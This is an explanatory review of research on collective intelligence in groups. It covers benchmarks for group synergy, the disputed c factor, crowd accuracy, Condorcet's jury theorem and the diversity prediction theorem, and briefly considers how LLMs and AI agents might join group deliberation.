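# Collective intelligence in groups and how AI may change its conditions

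## When a group counts as smarter than its members

Collective intelligence is a group's capacity to perform better than its members would alone. The task may be making a judgement, solving a problem or producing a creative work, and the group may be a jury, a surgical team or thousands of volunteers writing an encyclopedia. Psychologists began comparing groups with individuals at the end of the nineteenth century, and economists, computer scientists and management researchers have since joined them. The subject has grown now that people use artificial intelligence (AI) in group work, because a system that writes, summarises and answers questions can change what members think of and tell each other.

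*Collective intelligence in teams* (Janssens, Meslec and Leenders, 2022) divides research on teams into two main streams. Researchers in the first look for a c factor, a single statistical factor said to capture how well a group performs across many tasks. Those in the second look for synergy, which is performance above a stated benchmark that comes from the joint process and not from any one member. Much of the disagreement about whether groups are clever comes from people using different benchmarks.

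### Average member, best member, separate workers

*Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) gives a hypothetical example in which one person pulls 100 kg and four people together pull 105 kg. The group outperforms the individual, but it falls far short of its members' combined ability, since four people pulling separately would have moved about 400 kg in total.

For example, Ana, Ben and Carla each answer the same ten true-or-false questions alone. Ana gets questions 1 to 9 right, Ben gets 1 to 5 and 10, and Carla gets 1 to 6. Then they confer and hand in a joint sheet with eight right answers. The average member scored seven, so the group has beaten its average member, which researchers call weak synergy. It has not beaten its best member, Ana, who scored nine, so it lacks strong synergy. For each question, at least one member knew the answer, so pooling their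 knowledge perfectly would have given a score of ten.

The third comparison is with a nominal group, the same number of people working separately. This keeps a group from getting credit merely for having more people. The experimenter combines the separate results afterwards and must choose whether to add them up, average them or keep only the best.

Groups usually outperform a typical individual but often fail to outperform the best of several individuals. In *The Task Space*, an experiment with 1,231 participants and 20 tasks, groups of three or six beat a randomly chosen lone worker on 19 tasks, but beat the best of an equal number of lone workers on only 5. But in *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014) had 48 groups of students rank twelve objects by their usefulness after a plane crash in the Canadian cold, first alone and then together.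 Judged against experts' rankings, the groups did only about as well as their average member and clearly worse than their best one.

The best-member test is hard to pass, partly because the highest scorer was probably also a little lucky, so the group has to beat that luck as well as the person's skill. Groups do sometimes pass it. Janssens and colleagues describe an experiment at the University of Illinois in which groups of three, but not pairs, did better than the best of an equal number of individuals on problems with provable answers.

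### Process loss and the type of task

The psychologist Ivan Steiner gave the field its basic bookkeeping. Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, complained that researchers had often failed to separate what groups accomplish from what they are able to accomplish. His later equation makes the separation explicit:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

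Potential productivity is what a group could achieve if its members combined their resources perfectly. Process loss is the gap between that and what the group does achieve. In *Why Teams Don't Work* (2015), one of Steiner's students at Illinois recalls being surprised that the equation had no term for gains. Richard Hackman and Charles Morris added one in 1975 to cover cases where working together makes members more capable or more motivated than they would be alone.

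To calculate the potential, one has to know how the task combines individual contributions. Steiner's types, with examples from Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck and from the textbook chapter *Working Groups*, are these:

| Task type | How contributions combine | Example | What the group could reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | They add up | Pulling a rope | The sum of the members' separate efforts |
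| Compensatory | They average out | Guessing the temperature of a room | The average guess, often closer than most single guesses |
| Disjunctive | The group settles on one member's answer | Solving a logic problem | The level of the best member |
| Conjunctive | Every member has to succeed | Climbing a mountain on one rope | The level of the weakest member |

Whether a bigger group does better depends on the type of task. Suppose each person has an even chance of succeeding alone, independently of the others. On a disjunctive task, where one success is enough, two people have a 75% chance and three have 87.5%. Once there are twenty, another person adds almost nothing. On a conjunctive task, where everyone must succeed, three people have a 12.5% chance, and each additional person halves it. Climbers can reduce this problem by dividing the work, for example by sending the strongest ahead to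 fix ropes for the rest.

Groups lose performance through poor coordination and reduced motivation. In a classic rope-pulling study by the French engineer Max Ringelmann, groups of eight pulled at 49% of their members' average ability. *Ringelmann effect* (Ingham et al., 1974) takes this figure from an earlier summary. The men may have pulled at different moments, or each may have pulled less hard because nobody could tell. Both problems occur in mental work too. Brainstorming groups rarely produce as many ideas as the same number of people writing alone, mainly because only one person can talk at a time. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016), teams of up to 32 people mapped a crisis online. Team members put in less effort than people working alone, partly by drifting towards the easier sub-tasks.

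On disjunctive tasks, the most common failure is that a member has the right answer and the group rejects it. *Working Groups* gives the example of working out how much a man makes if he buys a horse for $50, sells it for $60, buys it back for $70 and sells it again for $80. The answer is $20. In one study, only 80% of the groups that considered the right answer chose it. A member's status also affects whether the group accepts their answer. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 experiment by E. Paul Torrance with three-man US Air Force crews. One crew in ten failed to adopt the right solution when the pilot had it beforehand, compared with one in three when the gunner, the lowest in rank, had it.

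### The assembly bonus effect

Barry Collins and Harold Guetzkow proposed in 1964 that a group could do more than avoid wasting what its members bring, the limit assumed so far. In their assembly bonus effect, good interaction lets members combine their knowledge into a result better than any combination of their separate efforts. Propp's *In Search of the Assembly Bonus Effect* contrasts this with a reductionist critique that a group will at best equal the sum of its parts.

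The best-known evidence for the effect comes from a 1989 study of student teams by Larry Michaelsen, Warren Watson and Robert Black. Students took each course exam alone and then immediately retook it as a team, and both scores counted towards their grades. Of 222 teams, 215 outscored their best member. Unlike groups of strangers in a laboratory, these teams were experienced and had something at stake.

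R. Scott Tindale and James Larson objected that a total score cannot show a bonus. If Ana, Ben and Carla had handed in ten right answers on the quiz, they would have beaten Ana's nine, but only by adding question 10, which Ben already knew. As evidence of a bonus, Tindale and Larson wanted questions that the team got right and no member had got right alone. Their baseline was a rule called "truth wins", under which the team adopts the right answer if any member has it. Judged question by question, the teams did worse than even this rule predicts. In Tindale, Larson and colleagues (1992), *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance?*, Michaelsen's side replied that the critics had misapplied their computer simulation and that their own replication data were too limited. Tindale and Larson maintained their objection. Three years later, Mark Stasson and Scott Bradshaw found a bonus in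 total scores but none in single questions.

That later result suggests both sides were right about different things. On a long test, a team that listens to whoever knows the answer will usually beat its best member, and that may be all a teacher or employer wants. But the results from the 215 teams are weak evidence that discussion creates knowledge that no member had. Some of the teams' gain may also have come from seeing the questions a second time, which would have helped a student working alone too.

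### Crowds and teams

Groups can combine what their members know in two ways. In a crowd, members judge separately and somebody merges their answers by averaging or voting. Janssens and colleagues mention radiologists who each assess a patient for breast cancer without consulting the others. In a team, members argue, correct each other and split up the work, so what one person does depends on what another has just done.

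A crowd doesn't discuss its answers, so discussion can't mislead it, but a good argument can't help it either. It relies on the members' errors partly cancelling out, and copying spoils that. If Ana, Ben and Carla had simply voted on each question, they would have scored six, worse than their own average, because Ana would have been outvoted on questions 7, 8 and 9, and Ben on question 10. By talking they scored eight, so they must have persuaded each other of something. With a different spread of knowledge, voting could have scored higher than talking, and a persuasive Carla could have talked the other two out of right answers.

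### How complexity changes the result

Most laboratory tasks are simple, and a simple task gives a team many chances to lose time but few to save it. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Task complexity moderates group synergy* by varying only the complexity of one kind of task. Participants assigned students to rooms, trying to please the students as much as possible while meeting constraints, such as a requirement that two particular students be neighbours. An easy version had six students, four rooms and two constraints, and a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 constraints.

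In the first round, 1,200 people worked alone so that the researchers could measure each person's skill. The researchers then randomly assigned the 828 who returned for a second round to work alone or in groups of three that could talk by text chat. This round had five tasks, each limited to ten minutes, and produced usable data from 196 groups and 234 individuals. The researchers compared the real groups with nominal groups, each made up of three people who had worked alone. Each nominal group was represented either by a random member or by the member who had been highest-scoring, fastest or most efficient (score divided by time) in the first round.

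Groups produced better solutions than the random member at every level of complexity, but slightly worse ones than the highest scorer. They were less efficient than the selected individuals on simple versions of the task, but more efficient than all of them, including the most efficient, on the most complex version.

The researchers had a timestamp for every move, so they could measure how groups spent their time. Groups always lost some after finding their best solution, first by exploring further and then by taking longer to agree that they were done. This lost time was about the same however complex the task was, but the time groups saved by reaching their best solution sooner grew with complexity until it exceeded the loss. Groups also failed to submit the best solution they had found about 14% of the time, against 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. They tried more solutions than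 those individuals did, over a wider range, but did not find better ones.

Two features of the design favour the groups. The "best" individual is the one a manager would have picked from earlier results, who may not be the best on the day. Efficiency is also measured by elapsed time rather than total working time, which is three times as long for a group of three.

The pattern does not hold for every task. *The Task Space* reproduced it for room assignment, at least when comparing groups with their average member, but found the reverse in a Whac-a-Mole game, where groups did worse relative to individuals as the game got harder. Across its 20 tasks, the best predictor of a group's advantage was whether the task had a demonstrably correct answer. Groups had less of an advantage when it was uncertain whether a solution would work.

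Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026), in *Better together?*, found the opposite even on room assignment. Collaboration helped on the simple version and hurt on the complex one. Their participants could speak to each other, which may have taken more attention than typing. But they tested only 85 people, about half the number they had planned, with roughly seven groups at each level of complexity. Their complex version also had just eight students and eight constraints. This is weak evidence against the larger experiment, but it is a reason to be careful about extending that experiment's result to video calls.

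### Where AI comes in

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing to predict how a passage continues, then train it further to give useful answers. Current chatbots run on LLMs. Because many people consult the same few models, members of a group who never speak to each other may still be drawing on one source.

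An AI agent is an LLM given tools and a goal. It can search the web, run code, edit a file or send a message. The result of each action goes back into the model, which then produces the next step. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about a spreadsheet, an agent can open the spreadsheet and correct it.

Picture a hospital committee that has to choose a site for a new clinic. AI could enter its work in five ways:

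- Each member asks a chatbot for advice in private before the meeting, and the committee then deliberates as usual.
- An LLM facilitator steers the discussion, perhaps by summarising it or inviting a silent member to speak, without recommending a site.
- An AI agent joins as a member, with its own share of the work or its own opinion, which makes the committee a hybrid group.
- The hospital drops the committee and puts the question to one model, or to several agents that debate it.
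- A model draws on what doctors, planners and patients have written in public forums and reference works, whether or not those people know of the committee.

A hybrid group needs to be compared with the AI working alone, as well as with the earlier benchmarks. Suppose an LLM joins Ana, Ben and Carla for their quiz. The LLM alone gets all ten questions right, while the four of them together get nine. The three people have improved on their earlier score of eight, but they would have scored ten by copying the LLM's answers.

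## Whether groups have a general intelligence of their own

The comparisons so far judge a group on one task at a time. An employer who keeps a team together for years also wants to know whether a team that is good at one kind of work will be good at others. This is mostly true of individuals. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who are good at one kind of mental work are usually good at others, and he summarised the pattern with a single number for each person, the general factor or g. IQ tests mainly estimate g. The c factor is the proposed equivalent for groups.

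The case for it has four premises:

1. Groups that do well on one task tend to do well on others.
2. One factor accounts for far more of the differences between groups than any other.
3. A group's score on that factor predicts how it will do on new tasks.
4. The intelligence of the individual members does not explain the score.

Each premise has its critics, and someone who rejects one of them may accept the rest.

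### From task scores to a c score

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues proposed the c factor in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They gave groups a set of different tasks, much like an IQ test for individuals. In their first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. The score was based on five tasks: brainstorming, matrix reasoning (picking the shape that completes a pattern), judging a moral problem, planning a shopping trip, and typing.

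Ideas and solved puzzles come in different units, so the first step is to restate each result as a distance from the average group, in standard deviations. The second is to correlate every pair of tasks across the 40 groups. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that one says nothing about the other. The ten correlations were these:

| | Brainstorming | Matrix reasoning | Moral judgement | Shopping trip |
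| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix reasoning | .30 | | | |
| Moral judgement | .12 | .27 | | |
| Shopping trip | .21 | .38 | .18 | |
| Typing | .13 | .50 | .25 | .43 |

All ten correlations between tasks are positive, and they average .28. Groups that typed well together tended to be good at the puzzles, but only slightly better than other groups at brainstorming.

The third step is to find the weights, one per task, that make the weighted sum of a group's five results vary as much as possible across groups. (The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the variation.) Here the best weights are about .54 for matrix reasoning, .52 for typing, .48 for the shopping trip, .34 for moral judgement and .32 for brainstorming. This weighted sum is the first factor. Each standardised task contributes one unit of variance, and the first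 factor captures 2.16 of the five units, or 43%. The best sum uncorrelated with the first captures 18%.

A group's c score is a weighted sum of its scores on different tasks, and typing has a larger weight than brainstorming. A group that is outstanding at typing and average at everything else therefore gets a higher c score than one that is equally outstanding only at brainstorming.

How impressive is 43%? If every pair among *k* tasks had the same correlation *r*, the first factor's share would be:

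share = *r* + (1 − *r*) / *k*

With five tasks and an average correlation of .28, the formula gives 42%, so the headline figure is largely the average correlation in another form. The formula also gives the baseline for comparison, which is a first factor of 20% for five unrelated tasks and 33% for three. Chance correlations in a small sample push these baselines up a little. Woolley and colleagues allowed for that by running the same analysis on random data, and their first factor is well above the resulting threshold of 1.38 units, or 28% for five tasks.

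The 43% also includes luck, and skills that matter for only one task. A stricter method, principal axis extraction, first estimates how much of each task's variance is shared with the other tasks, then analyzes only that part. With this method, the first factor accounted for 31% of the variance in the first study and 35% in the second.

### What the score predicted in 2010

Members of the 40 groups took an individual intelligence test at the start, and each group finished by playing draughts against a computer. The game was the criterion task, which did not count towards the c score and so could be used to test it. Performance at draughts correlated .52 with the c score, but only .18 with the members' average intelligence and .13 with the intelligence of the cleverest member.

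The second study tested 152 groups of two to five people, using a different IQ test and giving some groups ten tasks instead of five. One factor again stood out, explaining 44% of the variance, while the next explained 20%. The new criterion was an architectural exercise in which groups designed and built a house, garage and pool from limited materials under strict building codes. IQ predicted the results of 63 people who did the exercise alone (.33). Average IQ was a weaker predictor for groups (.18, not statistically significant), and the c score predicted their results better than average IQ did.

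Across both studies, c correlated .15 with members' average intelligence and .19 with the highest-scoring member's. Members' skill at reading emotions, equal speaking turns and the share of women predicted c, while cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not. A later section discusses these three predictors.

The gap between .33 for individuals and .18 for groups could easily have arisen by chance in samples of this size. The link between c and the criterion tasks is the stronger result, and it appeared twice.

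### Whether the tasks go together

In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) gathered 171 correlations between group tasks from 12 samples. All but eight were positive, though most were weak, with 59% between 0 and .30 and only 8% at .50 or above.

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and objected that a factor built on such correlations explains little about many of the tasks. Rowe and colleagues list each task's loading, which is its correlation with the factor. The square of the loading is the share of the task's variance that the factor explains. In the first 2010 study, that share was 53% for matrix reasoning but 10% for brainstorming. In the ten-task version of the second study, it was 56% for completing words but 1% for moral judgement, so knowing a group's c score would barely help to predict how well it reasons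 about moral problems.

Across eight samples, the c factor explained an average of about 30% of the variance in a task. Some statisticians require at least 50% to call something a general factor. But Rowe and colleagues also found 30% when they ran the same calculation on 85 students' results from a short individual IQ test. Rejecting c on this ground alone would therefore mean rejecting much of individual intelligence testing too.

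Credé and Howardson also suspected that two artefacts had inflated even the weak correlations. One is low effort. If a few groups don't try, they will score badly on every task, and scores will correlate across tasks even if nothing else connects them. The other is the ability of individual members. If Ana is quick at everything, her group will tend to do better at everything, and the resulting correlation will look like a property of the group even though it comes from Ana.

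Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the critics had misinterpreted the loadings, and that the data did not support treating members' effort and abilities as artefacts. They agreed that the measures needed improving.

Effort arguably shouldn't be called an artefact, because a team that tries hard at everything really will do better at everything, which is useful for an employer to know. But to the extent that effort explains the c score, the score measures diligence, and calling it intelligence is misleading. The objection about Ana is more serious, and it belongs with the question of members' IQ below.

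### One factor or several

In *Not As Smart As We Think*, Barlow and Dennis (2016) looked for a collective intelligence factor in 86 groups that communicated by computer and did not find one. In *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, a summary for a business blog, Barlow concluded that a group's performance depends more on the task and on how members communicate than on how intelligent they are.

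Their first factor accounted for 42% of the variance, almost the same as in 2010. But they used only three tasks, and three unrelated tasks would have given 33%. Half of the correlations they reported were not positive. A first factor of 30 to 50%, a range researchers borrowed from individual IQ tests, therefore means little without the number of tasks.

Working online probably doesn't explain why the factor disappeared. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) used a longer battery of eight tasks and found a first factor that explained 49% of the variance in groups that met in person and 41% in groups that used text chat. The choice of tasks is a more likely cause. Barlow and Dennis asked groups to think of ways to attract tourists, pick college applicants and plan a shopping trip, none of which has a single right answer as a puzzle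 does. Communication may matter as well. In another experiment by Barlow and Dennis, a factor appeared among 65 online groups that followed a procedure for coordinating their work, but not among 64 control groups. This is only weak evidence, because each condition had just three tasks.

In 2019, Graf, Gimpel and Barlow published a much larger analysis, *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams*, which found evidence against a general factor. They pooled 13 studies covering 745 teams, sorted the tasks into five types, such as generating ideas and resolving conflicts of interest, and estimated the correlation between each pair of types. The estimates ranged from −.17 to .17. The first factor accounted for 17% of the variance and the second for 15%, so neither dominated.

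These estimates are hard to reconcile with the raw data. Most of the 13 studies also appear in the count by Rowe and colleagues, in which 95% of correlations were positive. Brainstorming and matrix reasoning correlated at .30 in the first 2010 study, yet the pooled correlation between generating ideas and solving problems with correct answers is −.17. Graf and colleagues adjusted every estimate for whether the groups worked in person, online or both, and this adjustment may have lowered them all. They presented the analysis as work in progress.

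A later review by the same researchers, *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024), was narrower and more plausible. It found a single factor across well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles and numerical reasoning, but several factors were needed for ill-structured tasks, which involve planning, creativity or conflicting interests. The hospital committee's choice of a clinic site is an ill-structured task, so if the review is right, the committee's success with puzzles would do little to predict how well it chooses.

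The largest collection of data, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), supports the factor. It combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation between tasks was .27, and the factor accounted for 44% of the variance. But the 22 studies were all the researchers' own, about half of them were unpublished, and all used tasks from one online test battery. Pooling them shows that the result is stable with those tasks, but not whether the factor would appear with different ones, which is what most critics doubt.

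Rowe, Hattie and Munro gave 85 students, working in 29 groups, vocabulary questions, matrix puzzles, a brainstorming problem and a memory test about a short film. Scores on the tasks correlated at .26 on average, nearly the same as in the 2010 study, but two factors described the results better than one. The first covered fluid ability, or reasoning about new problems, and the second covered crystallised ability, or accumulated knowledge such as vocabulary.

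This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because neither model fit the data well. On a common index of how closely a model matches the data, where 1 is a perfect fit and about .90 is the usual minimum, the two-factor model scored .83 and the one-factor model .69. With 29 groups, a few unusual ones could also change the result.

The defenders have since moved towards a more complex model. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed data from the same 1,356 groups and found strong support for three factors, which they call collective memory, attention and reasoning. The model fitted especially well in established groups that had had time to develop ways of thinking together. It is hierarchical, so it allows for a general factor above the three. Research on individual intelligence developed similarly, from Spearman's single factor to models with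 g at the top and several narrower abilities beneath it.

Both camps now accept that group ability has parts, but they disagree about how much the parts have in common. The answer depends heavily on which tasks researchers include in the test battery. Woolley and colleagues picked theirs from the four quadrants of the psychologist Joseph McGrath's well-known scheme, which divides group tasks into generating, choosing, negotiating and executing. Rowe and colleagues object that such categories rest on judgement rather than an empirical standard. The catalogue of 102 team tasks in *The Task Space* could help, because it measures how similar any two tasks are. A factor drawn from tasks that are far apart by this measure would have a better claim to be general than one drawn from similar puzzles.

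### Predicting new tasks

A factor can be a by-product of the statistical method, so its supporters rely most on evidence that it predicts performance on other tasks. Rowe, Hattie and Hester pooled nine results from eight samples totaling 857 groups. On average, a group's c score (its score on the factor) correlated .26 with its performance on a criterion task outside the test battery. The true average could plausibly lie between .10 and .40.

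Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences between groups that c accounts for. The correlation of .52 for draughts in 2010 gives 27%, while a correlation of .26 gives 7%. That is still useful to someone choosing among many teams, but it's a poor basis for judging any one of them.

The samples also differ widely, perhaps too widely for the average to be meaningful. The criterion tasks included student projects, business presentations, how fast teams learned in the video game *League of Legends*, and a game in which players earn more if they coordinate without talking. c correlated .58 with how quickly groups improved in the coordination game, and .11 with grades on the presentations, which were given long after the test.

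The research team matters even more. Eight of the nine results came from Woolley and her collaborators. Rowe and colleagues reviewed 19 samples, seven of them independent of that team. They report that every attempt by the original team to reproduce the c factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed partly or completely.

The studies that "failed" did so in different ways. Barlow and Dennis found no general factor. Bates and Gupta found a strong one and attributed it to members' IQ. Rowe's own study, of the 29 student groups, found positive correlations but no successful prediction. The tasks also differed between laboratories, and no study repeated the 2010 procedure exactly.

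The failed prediction settles little because the study was small. Rowe's groups imagined that they had crashed on the moon and ranked 15 salvaged items by their value for survival. Their overall score on the battery correlated only .11 with how closely their rankings matched experts'. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a correlation of .52, the figure found in 2010. If the true correlation is .26, a study with 29 groups has only about a 28% chance of detecting it.

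In the same study, 30 of the students later shared their grades for group assignments at university. The grades correlated .47 with their group's battery score and .40 with their own IQ. So both predicted real work to some extent, though students with good grades may have been more willing to share them.

An independent laboratory could answer most of these questions by testing a few hundred groups. A study needs 84 groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .30, and only six of the 19 samples were that large.

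### Members' IQ

The fourth premise is what makes c interesting. If the score only reflects how clever the members are, an employer can test applicants individually instead of testing teams.

The pooled figures seem to favour c. In the five samples with the necessary data, 366 groups in all, Rowe and colleagues found that average IQ correlated only .06 with the criterion tasks. But three earlier meta-analyses of group performance had put that correlation at about .28 on average, slightly above the figure for c. Something about these five samples made IQ look unusually useless, and Rowe and colleagues suspect the measurements:

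- Groups and individuals usually took different tests. A c score from brainstorming and typing may differ from an IQ score simply because brainstorming and typing differ from IQ items.
- An average hides who did the work. If Carla does most of the thinking in every task, her ability drives both the c score and the criterion result, while the group's average IQ counts her for only a third.
- In at least one study, many members may have scored near the top of the IQ test, which leaves too little spread to predict anything.

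In three studies with 106 groups, Bates and Gupta (2017) reached the opposite conclusion from Woolley's team. According to Rowe and colleagues, members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group scores, and the statistical link was indistinguishable from a perfect one. Bates and Gupta's tests relied heavily on tasks known to measure individual intelligence well, such as matrix puzzles and filling in missing letters.

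The choice of tasks explains part of the conflict. In the 2024 study by Rowe and colleagues, members' average IQ correlated .69 with the groups' scores on matrix puzzles but only .24 with their scores on the whole battery of tasks. Members' IQ predicts group performance well on tasks that resemble an IQ test, and less well on tasks like brainstorming.

Different tests cannot fully explain the gap, because the first 2010 study also used matrix puzzles at both levels. Members did a set alone and groups did matrix reasoning together, but the correlation between members' average and the group's result was only .19. Chance would not readily produce a gap as wide as that between .19 and .69, even with only 40 and 29 groups. Perhaps the 2010 groups were worse at recognising which member had the right answer.

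Credé and Howardson took the IQ explanation furthest. They simulated what would happen if researchers gave individuals and groups the same tests and removed the members' own contribution from the group scores. Almost no shared variance remained for a c factor to explain. This result depends on assumptions about how individual ability affects group results. Running the experiment would provide better evidence. It would require parallel versions of validated tests for individuals and groups, and enough groups to separate individual-level from group-level effects.

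Rowe, Hattie and Hester advise organisations to keep relying on individual IQ tests for now. Their pooled data hardly support this advice, because IQ predicted performance on the criterion tasks less well than c did. They base the advice on the much longer record of individual testing and on their doubts about how these studies measured IQ. These are defensible reasons to be cautious about c, but they are not evidence that IQ explains c.

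Riedl and colleagues asked what best predicts the c score, and ranked how the group works together first, individual skill second and the make-up of the group third. At face value, this means that two teams with equally able members can achieve very different results, and that coaching might improve the weaker one.

The ranking depends on where the measures come from. The researchers' groups did their tasks on an online platform, which can also record how members go about them. If the process measures came from the same tasks as the c score, some of the correlation between them arises from that overlap. For example, a group that keeps working on the typing task until time runs out will show more effort and also produce more text. The correlation for individual skill, which was measured in a separate test, would not be inflated in this way. A fair comparison would measure process on one set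 of tasks and use it to predict scores on another.

Even if IQ doesn't explain the factor, the factor may not be a form of intelligence. Rowe and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by LePine and others of 138 studies of teamwork quality, meaning how well members plan, coordinate and deal with each other. It found a single overall factor that correlated .27 with team performance, about the same as c. The two correlations used different measures of success, so their similarity may be a coincidence. But a team that organises itself well would do better on most tasks, and that alone could produce positive correlations between scores on different tasks.

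### A high c score without synergy

A group can have a high c score and still do worse than its best member would alone. The c score compares groups with other groups, whereas synergy compares a group with its own members. Suppose two teams and their members take three tests, each scored out of 100:

| Task | Team Red together | Red's best member alone | Team Blue together | Blue's best member alone |
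| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles | 80 | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Brainstorming | 75 | 85 | 45 | 40 |
| Typing | 85 | 90 | 55 | 45 |

Red beats Blue on every task and would get the higher c score. But Red always does worse than its best member does alone, because its talented members get in each other's way. Blue's members are weaker, but they gain from working together, and the group does better than its best member on every task.

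The c score also cannot reveal a loss that all groups share. If poor coordination lowered the score of every group in a study by ten points on every task, each group would stay the same distance from the average, so the correlations, the factor and the c scores would not change. Even strong evidence for a c factor is therefore not evidence that groups outperform individuals.

The two may still be related in practice. Woolley and Ishani Aggarwal followed 59 teams of business students through four exams over six weeks, and Rowe, Hattie and Hester include the results in their meta-analysis. Teams with higher c scores improved faster (a correlation of .29). Their synergy, measured after allowing for what members had learned individually, also grew faster, with the same correlation. A correlation of that size is compatible with there being many teams like Red.

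## Why diversity and independence make group judgements accurate

A c score ranks groups against each other, but it cannot explain why a group would outperform its own members. The easiest case to explain is a crowd whose members never confer. In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, with prizes for the closest guesses. The statistician Francis Galton analysed the 787 usable entry cards and reported in *Vox Populi* (1907) that the median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight 1,198, an error of less than 1%.

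Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked these figures against Galton's worksheets and found that both were slightly wrong. The ox weighed 1,197 pounds and the median guess was 1,208. The mean, which Galton published only after a reader asked for it, was 1,197, the same as the ox's weight. Individual guesses were much less accurate, with about a quarter below 1,162 pounds and another quarter above 1,236.

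One competitor guessed exactly 1,197, so the crowd's median was less accurate than the best individual guess, and its mean was only as accurate. People often retell the story as if the crowd had beaten everyone in it. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015), for example, describes the median as better than any individual guess. The result that needs explaining is how easily the crowd beat its average member.

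### Diversity and independence are different things

The usual explanation is that the crowd was diverse and its members were independent. A group can have either property without the other. Cognitive diversity means that members bring different information, methods or ways of seeing a problem. Independence means that knowing one member's error gives no information about another's.

A group can be diverse without being independent. Suppose a nurse, an accountant and a town planner each estimate how many patients a new clinic will attract. The nurse works from waiting lists, the accountant from the budgets of similar clinics and the planner from bus routes, but all three scale their figures up using the same population forecast, which is 20% too high.

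Now suppose ten surveyors with the same training measure a field separately, using identical and accurate tapes. Their methods are not diverse, but each surveyor makes small slips unrelated to the others'. Because their errors are independent, averaging their measurements works very well.

Diversity still helps produce independence, because people who approach a problem differently tend to make different mistakes. The surveyors' identical training is harmless only because it is sound. If the course had taught all ten to hold the tape incorrectly, they would all be wrong in the same direction, and averaging their measurements would not remove the error.

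### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet showed that a majority can be right more often than its individual voters if they judge independently. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, regardless of how the others vote. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, because any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. So the majority is right 64.8% of the time. This rises to about 85% with 25 such voters and about 98% with 101, and it approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

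Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that there are two options, one of them correct, and that people vote for the one they believe is correct. The voters must also be independent, equally accurate and right more than half the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more voters lowers the group's accuracy further.

When members differ in accuracy, the majority may do worse than the best member. If Ana is right 90% of the time and Ben and Carla are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time, which is better than Ben or Carla but worse than Ana. If the votes are independent and each member's accuracy is known, the mathematically optimal weighting gives Ana's vote more weight than the other two combined, so the group should do what Ana says.

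Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time when deciding alone, but then has some chance of switching to the view of a famous commentator, who is also right 60% of the time. When the commentator is wrong, a voter gets the answer right only by finding it alone and then not switching. If the chance of switching is one in six, that happens half the time (0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5). If the chance is any higher, most voters in a large electorate will be wrong whenever the commentator is, so a majority vote among millions is only as accurate as one person.

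Voters can also make the same mistakes without copying anyone. If a forged document would fool most jurors who saw it, a jury of a thousand would almost certainly reach the wrong verdict.

### Why an average beats its average member

For numerical estimates there is a result that holds for any set of numbers, whether or not the people are independent. The social scientist Scott Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem:

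squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean, so it measures how much people disagree. To derive the formula, call the true value *θ*, one member's estimate *s* and the group's average *c*. That member's error has two parts:

*s* − *θ* = (*s* − *c*) + (*c* − *θ*)

Squaring both sides gives:

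(*s* − *θ*)² = (*s* − *c*)² + (*c* − *θ*)² + 2(*s* − *c*)(*c* − *θ*)

Averaging this over all members removes the last term, because deviations above the group's average exactly cancel those below it. The average squared error therefore equals the variance plus the squared error of the average, and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the formula.

Suppose the true value is 100, and Ana, Ben and Carla estimate 80, 100 and 150. Their average is 110.

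| | Estimate | Squared distance from the truth | Squared distance from the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 80 | 400 | 900 |
| Ben | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Carla | 150 | 2,500 | 1,600 |
| Average | 110 | 966.7 | 866.7 |

The group's squared error is 10² = 100, which equals the average of its members' squared errors minus the variance of their estimates (966.7 − 866.7). Since a variance cannot be negative, the group's squared error can never exceed that average. It can easily exceed the best member's, as it does here, because Ben has no error.

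Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that more diversity doesn't always mean a smaller error, because changing anyone's estimate changes both terms on the right. If Carla says 180 instead of 150, the variance more than doubles, to 1,866.7, but the average squared error rises even more, so the group's error doubles from 10 to 20. If Carla stays at 150 and Ana says 50 instead of 80, the variance nearly doubles, to 1,666.7, and the group's average is exactly right because Ana's larger error cancels Carla's.

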